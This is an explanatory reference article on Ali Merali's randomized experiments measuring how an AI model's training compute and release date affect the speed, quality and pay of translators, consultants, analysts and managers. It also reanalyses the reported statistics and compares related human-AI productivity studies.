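# Ali Merali's experiments on AI training compute and worker productivity

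## What Merali set out to measure

Ali Merali, an economics researcher at Yale University, runs experiments to measure how much more people get done with an AI model when its developer trains it with ten times more computing power. Merali randomly assigns large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) of different sizes to professionals, pays them to do tasks from their own line of work, and records how fast and how well they do them.

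Merali reported the results in two papers with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) tested 300 translators and found that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by about 12%. Merali (2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali forecast US productivity gains over a decade of about 7% in the first paper and about 20% in the second.

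### Training compute and the laws of model error

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the source of a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By this rule, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Merali puts training compute for the models in the translation experiment as high as the order of 10²⁵ FLOP.

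Quantities this far apart need a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies by ten, so that 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ sit at equal distances. Merali estimates that the compute behind leading models grew about 5,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. That is 3.7 steps (this reference's own calculation: log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 3.7). In both experiments Merali fits a straight line of the form

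outcome = a + b × log₁₀(training compute),

usually with adjustments for the particular task and the worker's language or profession. The number b is the compute slope, the estimated change in the outcome for each tenfold increase in training compute.

Merali's approach draws on machine learning, where researchers had already found regularities of this kind in a model's error. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, in proportion to C^(−0.050), if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more training. Since 10^(−0.050) is about 0.89, tenfold more compute lowers the loss by about 11% (this reference's own calculation), and the next tenfold increase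 lowers the remaining loss by about 11% again. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

However, returns diminish steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few percent. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide compute. These laws are patterns in data that no agreed theory explains, and why loss follows a power law remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten before the loss reached zero.

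For an economist, the larger gap is that loss doesn't measure economic value. A client pays for a translation or a report, and an 11% lower loss might make a useless draft usable or make no difference the client would notice. Merali calls the missing link an economic scaling law, meaning a measured relation between a model's training compute or release date and the productivity of the people who use it.

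Political scientists Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had tried something similar with persuasion in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). They had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and ran a randomized survey experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points (converted here from the published 1.26 points per unit of natural logarithm, 1.26 × 2.303). But two of the leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed to persuade better simply because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the leading models already did perfectly. A human outcome can therefore stop improving while a model's loss keeps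 falling, and the same could happen with economic outcomes.

### From "AI or no AI" to "which AI"

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define *human uplift studies* as randomized controlled trials or similar studies that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with how they would have performed otherwise. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example by being keener or more skilled, and a plain comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the tool.

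Most earlier trials compared two groups, one with an AI tool and one without. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, gives two examples. GitHub reported in 2022 that programmers with its Copilot assistant wrote a small web server in about one hour instead of two. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group, but did some tasks worse.

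Trials like these measure the value of one model at one moment, so comparing their results doesn't show how productivity changes with compute. Merali discusses two such studies. In one, call center workers gained 14% from a model trained with roughly 10²³ FLOP. In the other, people doing professional writing gained 40% from a model trained with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The second model had ten times the compute, but the jobs and the workers were different too, so nobody can tell how much of the 26-point gap is due to compute.

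Merali's answer is to randomize the model itself. Both experiments have thirteen models and a control group without AI, and all the participants in an experiment face the same set of tasks for their profession or language. This allows three separate estimates:

- The pooled AI effect is the difference between workers with any of the models and workers with none, as in the older trials.
- The compute slope relates outcomes to each model's training compute.
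- The release-date slope is the estimated change in an outcome for each month or year by which a model is newer. It takes in extra compute and also algorithmic progress, meaning improvement from better designs, data and training methods.

Randomization makes the workers comparable, but the models still differ in more than compute. A model trained with more compute is often also newer, with better training data and more polish, and the compute slope can include some of the effect of those differences. Hackenburg and colleagues went further to isolate size by giving all their open models the same additional training and comparing models within the same family where they could. Merali's papers describe no such step. The compute slope is therefore best read as a worker's combined gain from greater compute and whatever tends to come with it.

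The compute figures are also somewhat uncertain, since companies often keep them secret. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a later persuasion study that also plots its results against compute on a logarithmic scale, had to use estimates from the research group Epoch AI for closed models such as GPT-4.5. Merali faced the same problem, because the translators used at least one closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

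### Time, grades and earnings per minute

In both experiments, Merali measures how long workers take on each task and how human experts grade the result, on a scale that runs up to 7. A third measure, earnings per minute, combines speed and quality, and the pay rules differ between the experiments.

| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts, managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Average of three professional translators | Peers with over five years' experience |
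| Fixed pay | $10 for the full set of six tasks | $15 per task |
| Lowest acceptable grade | 2 | 2 |
| Bonus | $2 per task for a grade of 6 or more | $15 per task for a grade of 5 or more |

The 2025 paper reports two versions of the measure. Base earnings per minute is the fixed pay for an acceptable task divided by the minutes it took. Total earnings per minute includes the bonus. In an example made up for this reference, a consultant who earns a grade of 4 in 25 minutes makes $0.60 a minute on both measures. One who earns a 5 in 20 minutes makes $0.75 a minute in base earnings and $1.50 in total earnings. Raising the grade from 4 to 5 doubles the pay for the task, but raising it further to 7 adds nothing. At a given speed, a higher grade therefore increases total earnings per minute only if it crosses the bonus threshold, which Merali set.

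For a single worker, base earnings per minute are inversely proportional to time taken, but this doesn't hold for averages across workers. Suppose one worker takes 10 minutes and another takes 40. Their mean time is 25 minutes, and their mean base earnings are about $0.94 a minute. If the faster worker's time falls to 5 minutes and the slower worker's time doesn't change, mean time drops by only 10%, but mean earnings per minute rise by 80%. Because a few very fast workers can change mean earnings per minute a great deal, comparing any large gain in this measure with the change in time is useful.

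### Reading the estimates

Every slope in these papers is estimated from a limited number of people, so a new sample would give a somewhat different slope. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. In the simplest version of the translation result, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the time per task by 51.35 seconds, with a standard error of 15.82 seconds.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from about −82 to −20 seconds (this reference's own calculation). If researchers repeated the experiment many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero if compute made no difference. The translation estimate lies 3.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value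 of about 0.001, as Merali reports. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which is roughly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

With a standard error of 40 seconds, the same estimate would have a confidence interval from about −130 to +27 seconds and a p-value of about 0.20. The data would be consistent with either a two-minute saving or a small loss of time, so they would not establish that compute saves 51 seconds or that it has no effect.

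Merali sometimes reports changes in grades in standard deviations, which measure how widely grades spread around their average. When the outcome is the natural logarithm of time, a slope of b corresponds to a change in time of 100 × (e^b − 1) percent.

### The funding, and the problem of moving models

In July 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a $54,650 grant to Merali for a series of randomized trials on how much model scale affects human performance on economically relevant tasks. The money came from its program on potential risks from advanced AI, through the call for proposals already mentioned. In the call, Open Philanthropy reasoned that experts disagreed about what LLM systems would be able to do within a few years, and that sensible policy and safety work depended on the answer. Randomized trials of productivity came first in its list of example projects. The call closed after $2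 million in grants.

That same month, Merali registered the plan publicly in the American Economic Association's trial registry. The July 18 entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), describes thirteen models of varying training compute and a sample of professional online translators. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, supported the second experiment.

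In January 2026 Merali presented the second experiment to a wider audience in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and announced two further projects. One is ECONbench, a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who would complete standardized tasks each time a company releases a major model. The other would repeat the scaling experiments on multi-day research tasks in machine learning and scientific discovery. Searches of the web, news and preprint servers in early December 2026 found no published results from either project.

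ECONbench is a response to a weakness of one-off trials, which are often out of date by the time they are published. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, and several described this problem. Researchers can run an automated test on a new model at once, but an uplift study needs new participants. Paying the translators could cost up to $6,600 by this report's own calculation (300 people at a maximum of $22 each), before any payment to graders. Merali's samples are also large for the field, given that the median study in the interviews had 110 participants.

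Models can also change during a study. Developers update them without notice, and one interviewee described a model that began to refuse more requests partway through the work, when the earlier version was no longer available. Merali's tasks are short, about 10 minutes for translators and 26 for the other professionals, so a model has little time to change while any one participant is working. The multi-day trials will be more exposed to such changes. Control groups are also difficult to maintain, because AI is now built into so many everyday tools that it is hard to find workers who don't use it and even harder to make sure they don't use it during the study.

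Members of a standing panel also gain practice with AI over time, which makes the panel's results harder to interpret. In a single experiment with thirteen models, everyone takes part in the same period, so general familiarity with AI affects all the groups alike. But when a panel tests a new model every few months, faster work could come from the new model or from the added practice. To separate the two, ECONbench would have to randomly assign some members an older model in every round, which is possible only while that model remains available.

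Another way to avoid the cost is to run the test without people. In *CentaurBench*, released in August 2026, an AI model writes advice for a weaker model, which then does the job in place of a human worker. Researchers can rerun the test whenever a new model appears. But a weaker model may use advice very differently than a consultant with five years in the job would, and Merali wants to measure how people use the help.

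## The 2024 experiment with professional translators

Merali recruited 300 translators on the freelance marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr, 100 each to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of professional experience, and over 70% had three years or more. They rated their familiarity with AI translation at 4.15 out of 5.

Every translator began with a baseline task, without AI or other software. Merali used it to measure skill and excluded people whose translation was too poor. Translators then did five more tasks with either one of thirteen models or no AI. Each text was a paragraph of roughly 100 words. One summarized research on drug prices, another was a parliamentary question about a bad harvest, and a third was a literary passage about a marriage. Before each task, translators practiced with the model they would use.

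Three professional translators graded each text, and they could earn their own bonuses for giving grades close to the other graders' average. This discourages careless grading, but it also rewards graders for guessing what grades the others will give.

The sample was smaller than planned. In the registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali planned for 336 translators and 1,680 tasks after the baseline, or 120 for each model and for the control group. The experiment had 1,500 such tasks, about 107 per group. (The paper's total of 1,800 includes the baseline tasks.) By this reference's calculation, the 11% shortfall makes the standard errors only about 6% larger (√(1,680/1,500) ≈ 1.06). The entry also lists three primary outcomes, but the paper reports only two, the effect of compute on productivity and how that effect varies with skill. The third was whether the effect differs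 by language, which Merali planned to use as a measure of task complexity.

### Any model against no model

Translators took an average of 601 seconds per task without AI and 414 seconds with one of the thirteen models. Pooled across models, AI therefore saved 187 seconds per task, or 31%. This effect is highly statistically significant but not very precise, because translators did only 108 of the 1,500 tasks without AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87 to 287 seconds (calculated for this reference from a standard error of 51 seconds).

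The average grade was 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.148). When Merali adjusts for language and task, the gain is 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.10, which is significant (p ≈ 0.02, this reference's own calculation). The adjustment matters because grades differed far more between languages than between people with and without AI. Arabic translations scored about 1.7 points lower than Spanish ones. The Arabic graders may have been stricter, or the translations may have been worse, and the grades alone are not enough to tell which.

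### What ten times more compute added

The compute slopes come from the 1,392 tasks that translators did with a model. The table gives the simplest version of each regression, without adjustments for language or task. The confidence intervals are this reference's own calculations.

| Outcome | Change per tenfold compute (standard error) | 95% confidence interval | Merali's headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
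| Time per task | −51.4 seconds (15.8) | −82 to −20 seconds | 12.3% less time |
| Grade | +0.26 points (0.04) | +0.17 to +0.35 points | 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$0.19 ($0.08) | +$0.04 to +$0.34 | 16.1% more |

The effect on grades is the most precisely estimated of the three, at almost six standard errors from zero. It also helps explain why the pooled gain in grades was so small. By this reference's calculation from the fitted line, only models above about 10²⁴ FLOP raised grades above those of translators working without AI. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, Merali found that the quality of AI-assisted work was flat across models.

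The results for time are different because even the small models saved a lot of it. The fitted line gives about 480 seconds per task at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, near the bottom of the range, which is two minutes faster than the control group. At 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives about 375 seconds. By this reference's own calculation, roughly half of the total saving came from using a weak model, and the other half came from using a model with about a hundred times as much training compute.

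Merali also expresses the slopes per "GPT-jump", a 70-fold increase in training compute, which is roughly the average step between numbered GPT models. A GPT-jump equals about 1.845 tenfold steps (log₁₀ 70), and 12.3% × 1.845 gives Merali's figure of 22.7% less time. The same multiplication gives 0.33 standard deviations for grades and 29.7% for earnings per minute. Multiplying the time saving this way assumes that each tenfold step saves the same number of seconds. If each step instead cut the remaining time by 12.3%, a GPT-jump would save 21.5% by this reference's own calculation (1 − 0.877^1.845).

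According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, but probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The GPT-jump is still a unit for a 70-fold increase, but readers can no longer use it to predict how much compute the next numbered version will use.

### Checking the headline figures

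The 12.3% reduction in time for each tenfold increase in compute comes from dividing the slope of Merali's regression on seconds, about 51 seconds, by the average time with AI, 414 seconds. The appendix to the December 2024 version of the paper also has a regression on the logarithm of time, in which a tenfold increase in compute reduces time by only about 9%. At that rate, a GPT-jump saves about 16% of the time rather than 22.7% (this reference's own calculation, 1 − 0.91^1.845).

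Both regressions are valid, but they weight the data differently. A regression on seconds is heavily influenced by very long tasks. There must have been some, because the typical distance from the fitted line is 496 seconds, which is longer than the average task took. A regression on the logarithm of time treats a cut from 20 minutes to 18 the same as a cut from 5 minutes to 4.5. That makes 9% the better guide to a typical task. It is also the right number to compare with the 2025 experiment, where Merali used the logarithm of time throughout.

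Merali reports p = 0.001 for the earnings increase of $0.19 a minute, but the appendix lists a slope of 0.1921 with a standard error of 0.0755. The slope is therefore 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 (this reference's own calculation). The result is still significant by the usual convention, but a good deal weaker than the paper states.

The average of $1.18 a minute is odd too. If the $10 of fixed pay is split evenly over the six tasks, a translator who took the average 6.9 minutes and earned the $2 bonus for a high grade would make $3.67, or about $0.53 a minute, less than half the reported average. Unless Merali divided the pay differently, a minority of very fast translations must be raising the average. The Hindi results also suggest this, since Hindi translators earned $1.48 a minute more than Spanish ones after adjustment but were only 29 seconds faster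 on average. Some translators may have submitted the model's text almost unedited, but Merali doesn't examine this. Whatever the reason, time and grades are more reliable outcomes than earnings.

The tables treat all 1,392 tasks as independent observations, even though they come from at most 300 people and thirteen models. Merali doesn't say whether the standard errors are clustered (adjusted for similarities within a group), but they appear not to be. With ordinary standard errors, the ratio of the standard error to the typical distance from the fitted line depends only on the compute values, so it should be the same for every outcome. It is 0.0319 for time, grades and earnings (this reference's own calculation). Clustering would almost certainly have produced three different ratios.

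Whether this matters depends on the design. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should cluster standard errors when they assign a treatment to whole groups, or when they sample groups from a larger population and want to draw conclusions about that population. Similarity among people in a group is not enough reason to cluster.

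The first situation probably doesn't apply to the translators. If each person had kept the same model, or no model, for all five tasks, the number of tasks done without AI would be a multiple of five, but it was 108. At least some translators must therefore have switched between tasks, which fits the registry entry's plan to split translators into fourteen groups for each task. The second situation does apply to anyone generalizing from these 300 freelancers to translators in general.

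A bigger worry is that compute varies only between the thirteen models, since every task done with a given model has the same compute value. If the models' true average times scattered around the fitted line by about 50 seconds, for reasons such as better training data, that scatter would be only 1% of the unexplained variation. It would still raise the standard error on the time slope from 15.8 to about 23 seconds (this reference's own calculation, 15.8 × √(1 + 106 × 0.01), with 107 tasks per model). With only thirteen models, the time slope would then be barely significant. The effect on grades would remain clearly significant, but the effect on earnings would not be significant.

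### Did slower translators gain more?

Merali split the translators at the median time on the baseline task, calling the faster half high-skill and the slower half low-skill. This measures only speed, so a slow and careful translator counts as low-skill. For each tenfold increase in compute, time fell by 4.9% in the faster half and by 21.1% in the slower half, a significant difference (p = 0.017). Merali describes the slower half's improvement as more than four times larger and suggests that better models could affect wage inequality between workers.

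But both percentages are calculated from the same average time, 427 seconds across all 1,500 tasks. The regression slopes are about 21 seconds for the faster half and 90 seconds for the slower half, and dividing each by 427 gives 4.9% and 21.1%. As a share of each half's own average time, the figure would be higher than 4.9% for the faster half and lower than 21.1% for the slower half.

Each half's average can be calculated from the regression without language and task adjustments, assuming both halves used models with the same mean compute. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. The main time regression implies a mean of about 10^24.79 FLOP. The calculation below is this reference's own.

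| | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with AI | 796.7 − 22.7 × 24.79 ≈ 233 seconds | 2,812.1 − 89.2 × 24.79 ≈ 600 seconds |
| Saving per tenfold compute | 22.7 seconds | 89.2 seconds |
| Saving as a share of own average | about 10% | about 15% |

In percentage terms, the fourfold gap between slower and faster translators shrinks to about 1.5-fold (15% against 10%), or about 1.7-fold with the adjusted slopes of 21 and 90 seconds. Merali tested the significance of the gap in seconds, which would appear even if compute sped up both halves by the same percentage. A rough test of the percentage gap gives p ≈ 0.6, though it probably overstates the uncertainty because the regression assumes that times vary as much in the faster half as in the slower one. Still, the data don't clearly show that slower translators gain more in proportion to their time.

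The percentage of time saved is the relevant measure for pay and inequality because a translator's output per hour depends on it. By these estimates, the slower half of translators take about 2.6 times as long per task as the faster half, and a tenfold increase in training compute reduces this ratio to about 2.4.

### The range of models and tasks

Merali names three limits on the results: the experiment covers a single skill, the tasks were short, and the models span just over two orders of magnitude of compute. Translating a paragraph is also close to what a language model can do alone, so the results may not generalize well to work where the model handles only part of the job. The translators rated the tasks' similarity to their normal work at 3.53 out of 5.

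The range of compute matters most for forecasting. Merali mentions a projection that leading models might use 10,000 times more compute within six years, which is four tenfold steps, nearly twice the range in the experiment. A linear trend in seconds can't continue forever, because it would eventually predict that a translation takes no time.

All thirteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones soon followed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost thirteen times its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It inferred the Claude figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. When compute is estimated this way, the slope of productivity against compute partly measures how productivity rises with benchmark scores.

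Training methods also changed around September 2024, just after the experiment, when developers found ways to train "reasoning" models. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these models match the performance of older ones with about a tenth of the initial training compute. A slope measured on the older models could therefore badly underestimate how much a reasoning model trained with the same amount of compute helps a translator.

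## The 2025 experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers

Merali's second experiment used newer models and longer, more varied tasks than translating a paragraph. The thirteen models ranged from Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Most of the 500-plus participants came from the online research platform Prolific. Participants had to earn over $40,000 a year, have at least a year of experience in their profession, and pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. Nearly half had five or more years of experience.

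Merali wrote three tasks for each profession and gave each participant one of them. A data analyst might calculate confidence intervals for a test of four checkout pages, and a manager might choose between three steel suppliers for a $50 million transit hub. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. After a practice attempt, participants used their assigned model through a plain chat website that Merali could monitor.

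About a third of the participants worked without AI. The regressions on compute use 316 tasks done with a model, or about 24 per model, compared with 107 per model in the translation experiment. The design is therefore much better suited to comparing AI with no AI than to comparing one model with another.

### The registered plan

Merali registered the experiment in May 2025 with sixteen models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. He planned for 250 people to each do a baseline task and then three more, for a total of 750 tasks after the baseline. The final experiment had twice as many people but only about 480 graded tasks. The registry entry lists the effect of compute on time as the main test, and the paper reports it. The paper does not report the next test listed, which was how that effect varies with a person's baseline ability.

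The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it included the release-date slope, the paper's headline result. The registered end date was July 31, 2025, a week before OpenAI released GPT-5, so at least some of the work took place later than planned. The registration number printed in the paper belongs to the translation trial, but the correct one appears to be AEARCTR-0015945.

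### What the 81% and 146% measure

Merali reports that access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81% and total earnings per minute by 146%. The gains in dollars are statistically significant, but the percentages are too high because Merali divides by the regression's constant as if it were the control group's average. The regression adjusts for profession and task, so its constant is the predicted earnings per minute for one reference task done without AI, which is considerably lower than that average.

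| | Base earnings per minute | Total earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, adjusted for profession and task | $0.558 | $1.060 |
| Regression constant | $0.686 | $0.727 |
| Merali's percentage | 81% | 146% |
| Gain, unadjusted | $0.492 | $0.955 |
| Control group's actual average | $0.982 | $1.342 |
| Percentage from the unadjusted figures | 50% | 71% |

Dividing the adjusted gains by the control group's actual averages gives 57% and 79%. (These percentages and those in the last row are this reference's own calculations.)

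Even a 50% gain looks odd given how little time people saved. People without AI took 1,600 seconds on average, and people with AI took 101 seconds (6%) less. After adjustment, the saving is 143 seconds with a standard error of 116, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.22, calculated for this reference).

As with the translators, very fast workers explain most of the difference. At the control group's average time of 26.7 minutes, the fixed pay of $15 comes to $0.56 a minute, but the group actually averaged $0.98. At the AI group's average time of 25 minutes, it comes to $0.60 a minute, but that group averaged $1.47. AI must have made very fast submissions more common, or even faster, while reducing the average time only slightly.

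If the same people are always fast and take on more work when they finish, average earnings per minute is a reasonable guide to an employer's output. If speed varies from task to task, or everyone has a fixed number of tasks, average time is the better guide, and output per hour rises by only 7% to 10% (1,600/1,499 and 1,600/1,457). Each participant did only one task, so the experiment can't show which case applies.

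AI also raised grades by 0.60 points, or 0.34 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Merali attributes 53% of the gain in total earnings to speed and 47% to quality, but the quality share is probably too large because people who work faster also earn their bonuses in fewer minutes.

### Newer models, or any model at all?

Merali's main result is that each year of model progress cuts the time per task by 8%. The estimate comes from regressing the logarithm of time on the model's release date, counted in months since November 2022. The slope is −0.0069 a month, which is about −8% a year (100 × (e^(−0.0069 × 12) − 1)). The p-value is about 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 15% less time a year (this reference's own calculation).

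The regression includes the people who worked without AI, and Merali assigns them month zero, as if they had used a model from November 2022. The slope therefore mixes the benefit of having a newer model with the benefit of having any model. If all thirteen models were equally helpful, the regression would still show progress over time, because everyone with AI has a later date than everyone without it.

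The size of this effect can be estimated. If every model gives the same gain G, the expected slope is

G × pμ / (σ² + pμ²),

where p is the share of people without AI, μ is the average release month of the models and σ is the standard deviation of those months. About 34% of the sample had no AI (161 of 477). If the release dates are evenly spaced from month 8 to month 33, μ is 20.5 and σ is about 7.8, so the expected slope is 0.034 × G. The table applies this to the earnings results, using the pooled AI effect as G. The expected slopes are this reference's own calculation.

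| Outcome | Pooled AI effect | Expected monthly slope if all models were equally good | Merali's monthly slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earnings per minute | $0.558 | $0.019 | $0.019 |
| Total earnings per minute | $1.060 | $0.036 | $0.037 |

The match is almost exact. If every model saved the same 18% of time, that alone would produce the whole 8% a year. The even spacing is an assumption, and the data are too noisy to rule out a real improvement between models. But the release-date slopes are not good evidence of improvement, since they would look about the same without it.

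The compute slope avoids this problem because Merali estimates it only among people who had a model. This was the main test Merali registered, and the result is inconclusive. A tenfold increase in compute reduces time by an estimated 5.9%, with a p-value of about 0.31. (The paper also gives 6.3%, which appears to come from reversing the sign in the exponential formula.) By this reference's calculation, the confidence interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. The translators' slope of about 9% is well inside that interval, so the two experiments are compatible, but the second is also compatible with no effect. By profession, the estimates are about 9% less time for analysts and managers and 6% more for consultants, none of them significant.

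### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Merali uses the two slopes to estimate how much of each year's progress comes from larger training runs:

1. The release-date slope gives the total annual fall in log time, 0.0069 × 12 ≈ 0.083.
2. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period, which is 0.785 of a tenfold step. Multiplied by the compute slope of 0.0608, this gives 0.048.
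3. The remainder, 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035, is algorithmic progress.

The paper's abstract gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithms, but its discussion section gives 58% and 42%, which matches the arithmetic.

The subtraction has a more serious flaw than rounding, because the total comes from a sample that includes people without AI, while the compute slope comes from a sample that excludes them. Part of the remainder is therefore the benefit of having AI, which is neither compute nor algorithmic progress.

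The method also tends to overstate compute's share, because the compute slope includes some of the benefit of the better algorithms in newer models. If every model lay exactly on the trend of 6.1-fold growth a year, compute and release date would be interchangeable, and Merali's method would attribute all progress to compute, whatever the real cause.

The usual remedy is to put both variables in one regression, so that the compute slope compares models of the same age. Merali says the paper does this, but none of its thirty regression tables includes both. Doing so might not have helped much with only thirteen models. The experiment doesn't establish a split, because the compute slope is so imprecise that compute's share could be anywhere from below zero to above 100%, even if the total were known exactly (this reference's own calculation).

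### Better models, but not better work?

The paper's most surprising result is that models trained with more compute gave better answers on their own but did not visibly improve the answers of people using them. Merali gave eleven models the five tasks that need no outside tools, and experts graded their answers by the same standards as people's. A tenfold increase in compute raised the models' grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 on these tasks without AI and about 4.3 with it, and which model they had made no visible difference (a slope of −0.03 points, p ≈ 0.85).

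Merali concludes that people improve the drafts of weak models but make those of strong models worse. The switch happens at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the fitted line for models working alone, where the model's grade reaches 4.35 (this report's calculation, log₁₀ FLOP = (4.35 + 8.342)/0.513 ≈ 24.7).

The evidence for a flat line is weak, since it rests on 167 tasks, or about 13 per model. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points, which includes the translators' 0.25. (In standard deviations, the upper end is about 0.16, just below the translators' 0.18.) Better models may therefore have improved people's work by about as much as they did in the first experiment. The interval excludes 0.51, and the difference between the two slopes is significant (p ≈ 0.01, this reference's own calculation). People seem to have gained less than the better models offered, but they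 may still have gained a good deal.

In another of Merali's tables, grades on the same tasks rise by 0.032 points for each month later that a model was released (p < 0.001). This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat line, because the regression includes people without AI at month zero. With them included, the formula above gives an expected slope of about 0.029 even if all models were equally good.

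It is also unclear whether participants spoiled good drafts. The models working alone received the whole task as a prompt, while a participant might have asked only for an outline, or left out half the instructions, and so never seen an answer that would have scored a 6. Merali could check this by comparing submissions with the monitored chats, but the paper doesn't. The pay rules don't explain well why people would spoil good drafts, because submitting a draft worth a 6 unchanged would have doubled their pay and saved them time.

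Earlier research makes part of the result less surprising. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss was 0.54 where the AI was better alone, but the combination beat both by 0.46 where the person was better. In one example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

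Most of those experiments asked people to choose between fixed options, and few involved writing. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

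The strongest models Merali tested fit this pattern, but the pattern doesn't imply a flat line. In both meta-analyses, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. The hotel reviewers were 4 points worse than the AI alone but 14 points better than people without it.

Practice might narrow the gap. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 re-analysis of the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis, found that most of the studies gave participants no feedback on their results. It found tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together in the studies that did. Merali's participants each did only one paid task, so they had little chance to learn that a strong model's draft was better than their own revision.

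### Tasks that need tools

Merali classes four of the nine tasks as agentic. Three require facts or data from long International Monetary Fund reports, and the fourth requires making a Gantt chart (a bar chart of a project's schedule) in a spreadsheet. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on the other tasks but by only $0.34 on the agentic ones, a gain that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two gains is narrowly significant (p = 0.043).

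Merali also argues that agentic work benefits more slowly from model progress, with task time falling by 4.8% a year, compared with 10.7% for other tasks. This difference nearly disappears in Merali's regressions with full background controls, which give 9.6% and 10.5% (converted here from monthly slopes of −0.0084 and −0.0092). The compute slopes are also similar for the two task types. The evidence that AI helps less with agentic tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that its help with them improves more slowly.

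Both results come from models that could only exchange text with the user. Participants had to open the reports, find the relevant pages and draw the chart themselves, so the experiment measured how much a chatbot helps with work done mostly outside the chat. Merali acknowledges that the results probably understate what AI could do.

Agents that operate a computer themselves have since become common. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms, draft summaries in an email or document editor, and analyze data and plot the results. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

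The amount an agent is allowed to spend on a task also affects its performance. In Mercor's (2026) test of accounting work, Claude Fable 5's score rose from about 13% with a $1 budget to 56% with a $50 budget. Training compute was the same in both cases, so a slope like Merali's would not measure this gain.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also tried to measure how AI's speed-up changes as models improve. In early 2025 it let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a random half of their own tasks. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial with newer tools that August. For the ten developers who returned, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction. Neither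 estimate was statistically significant.

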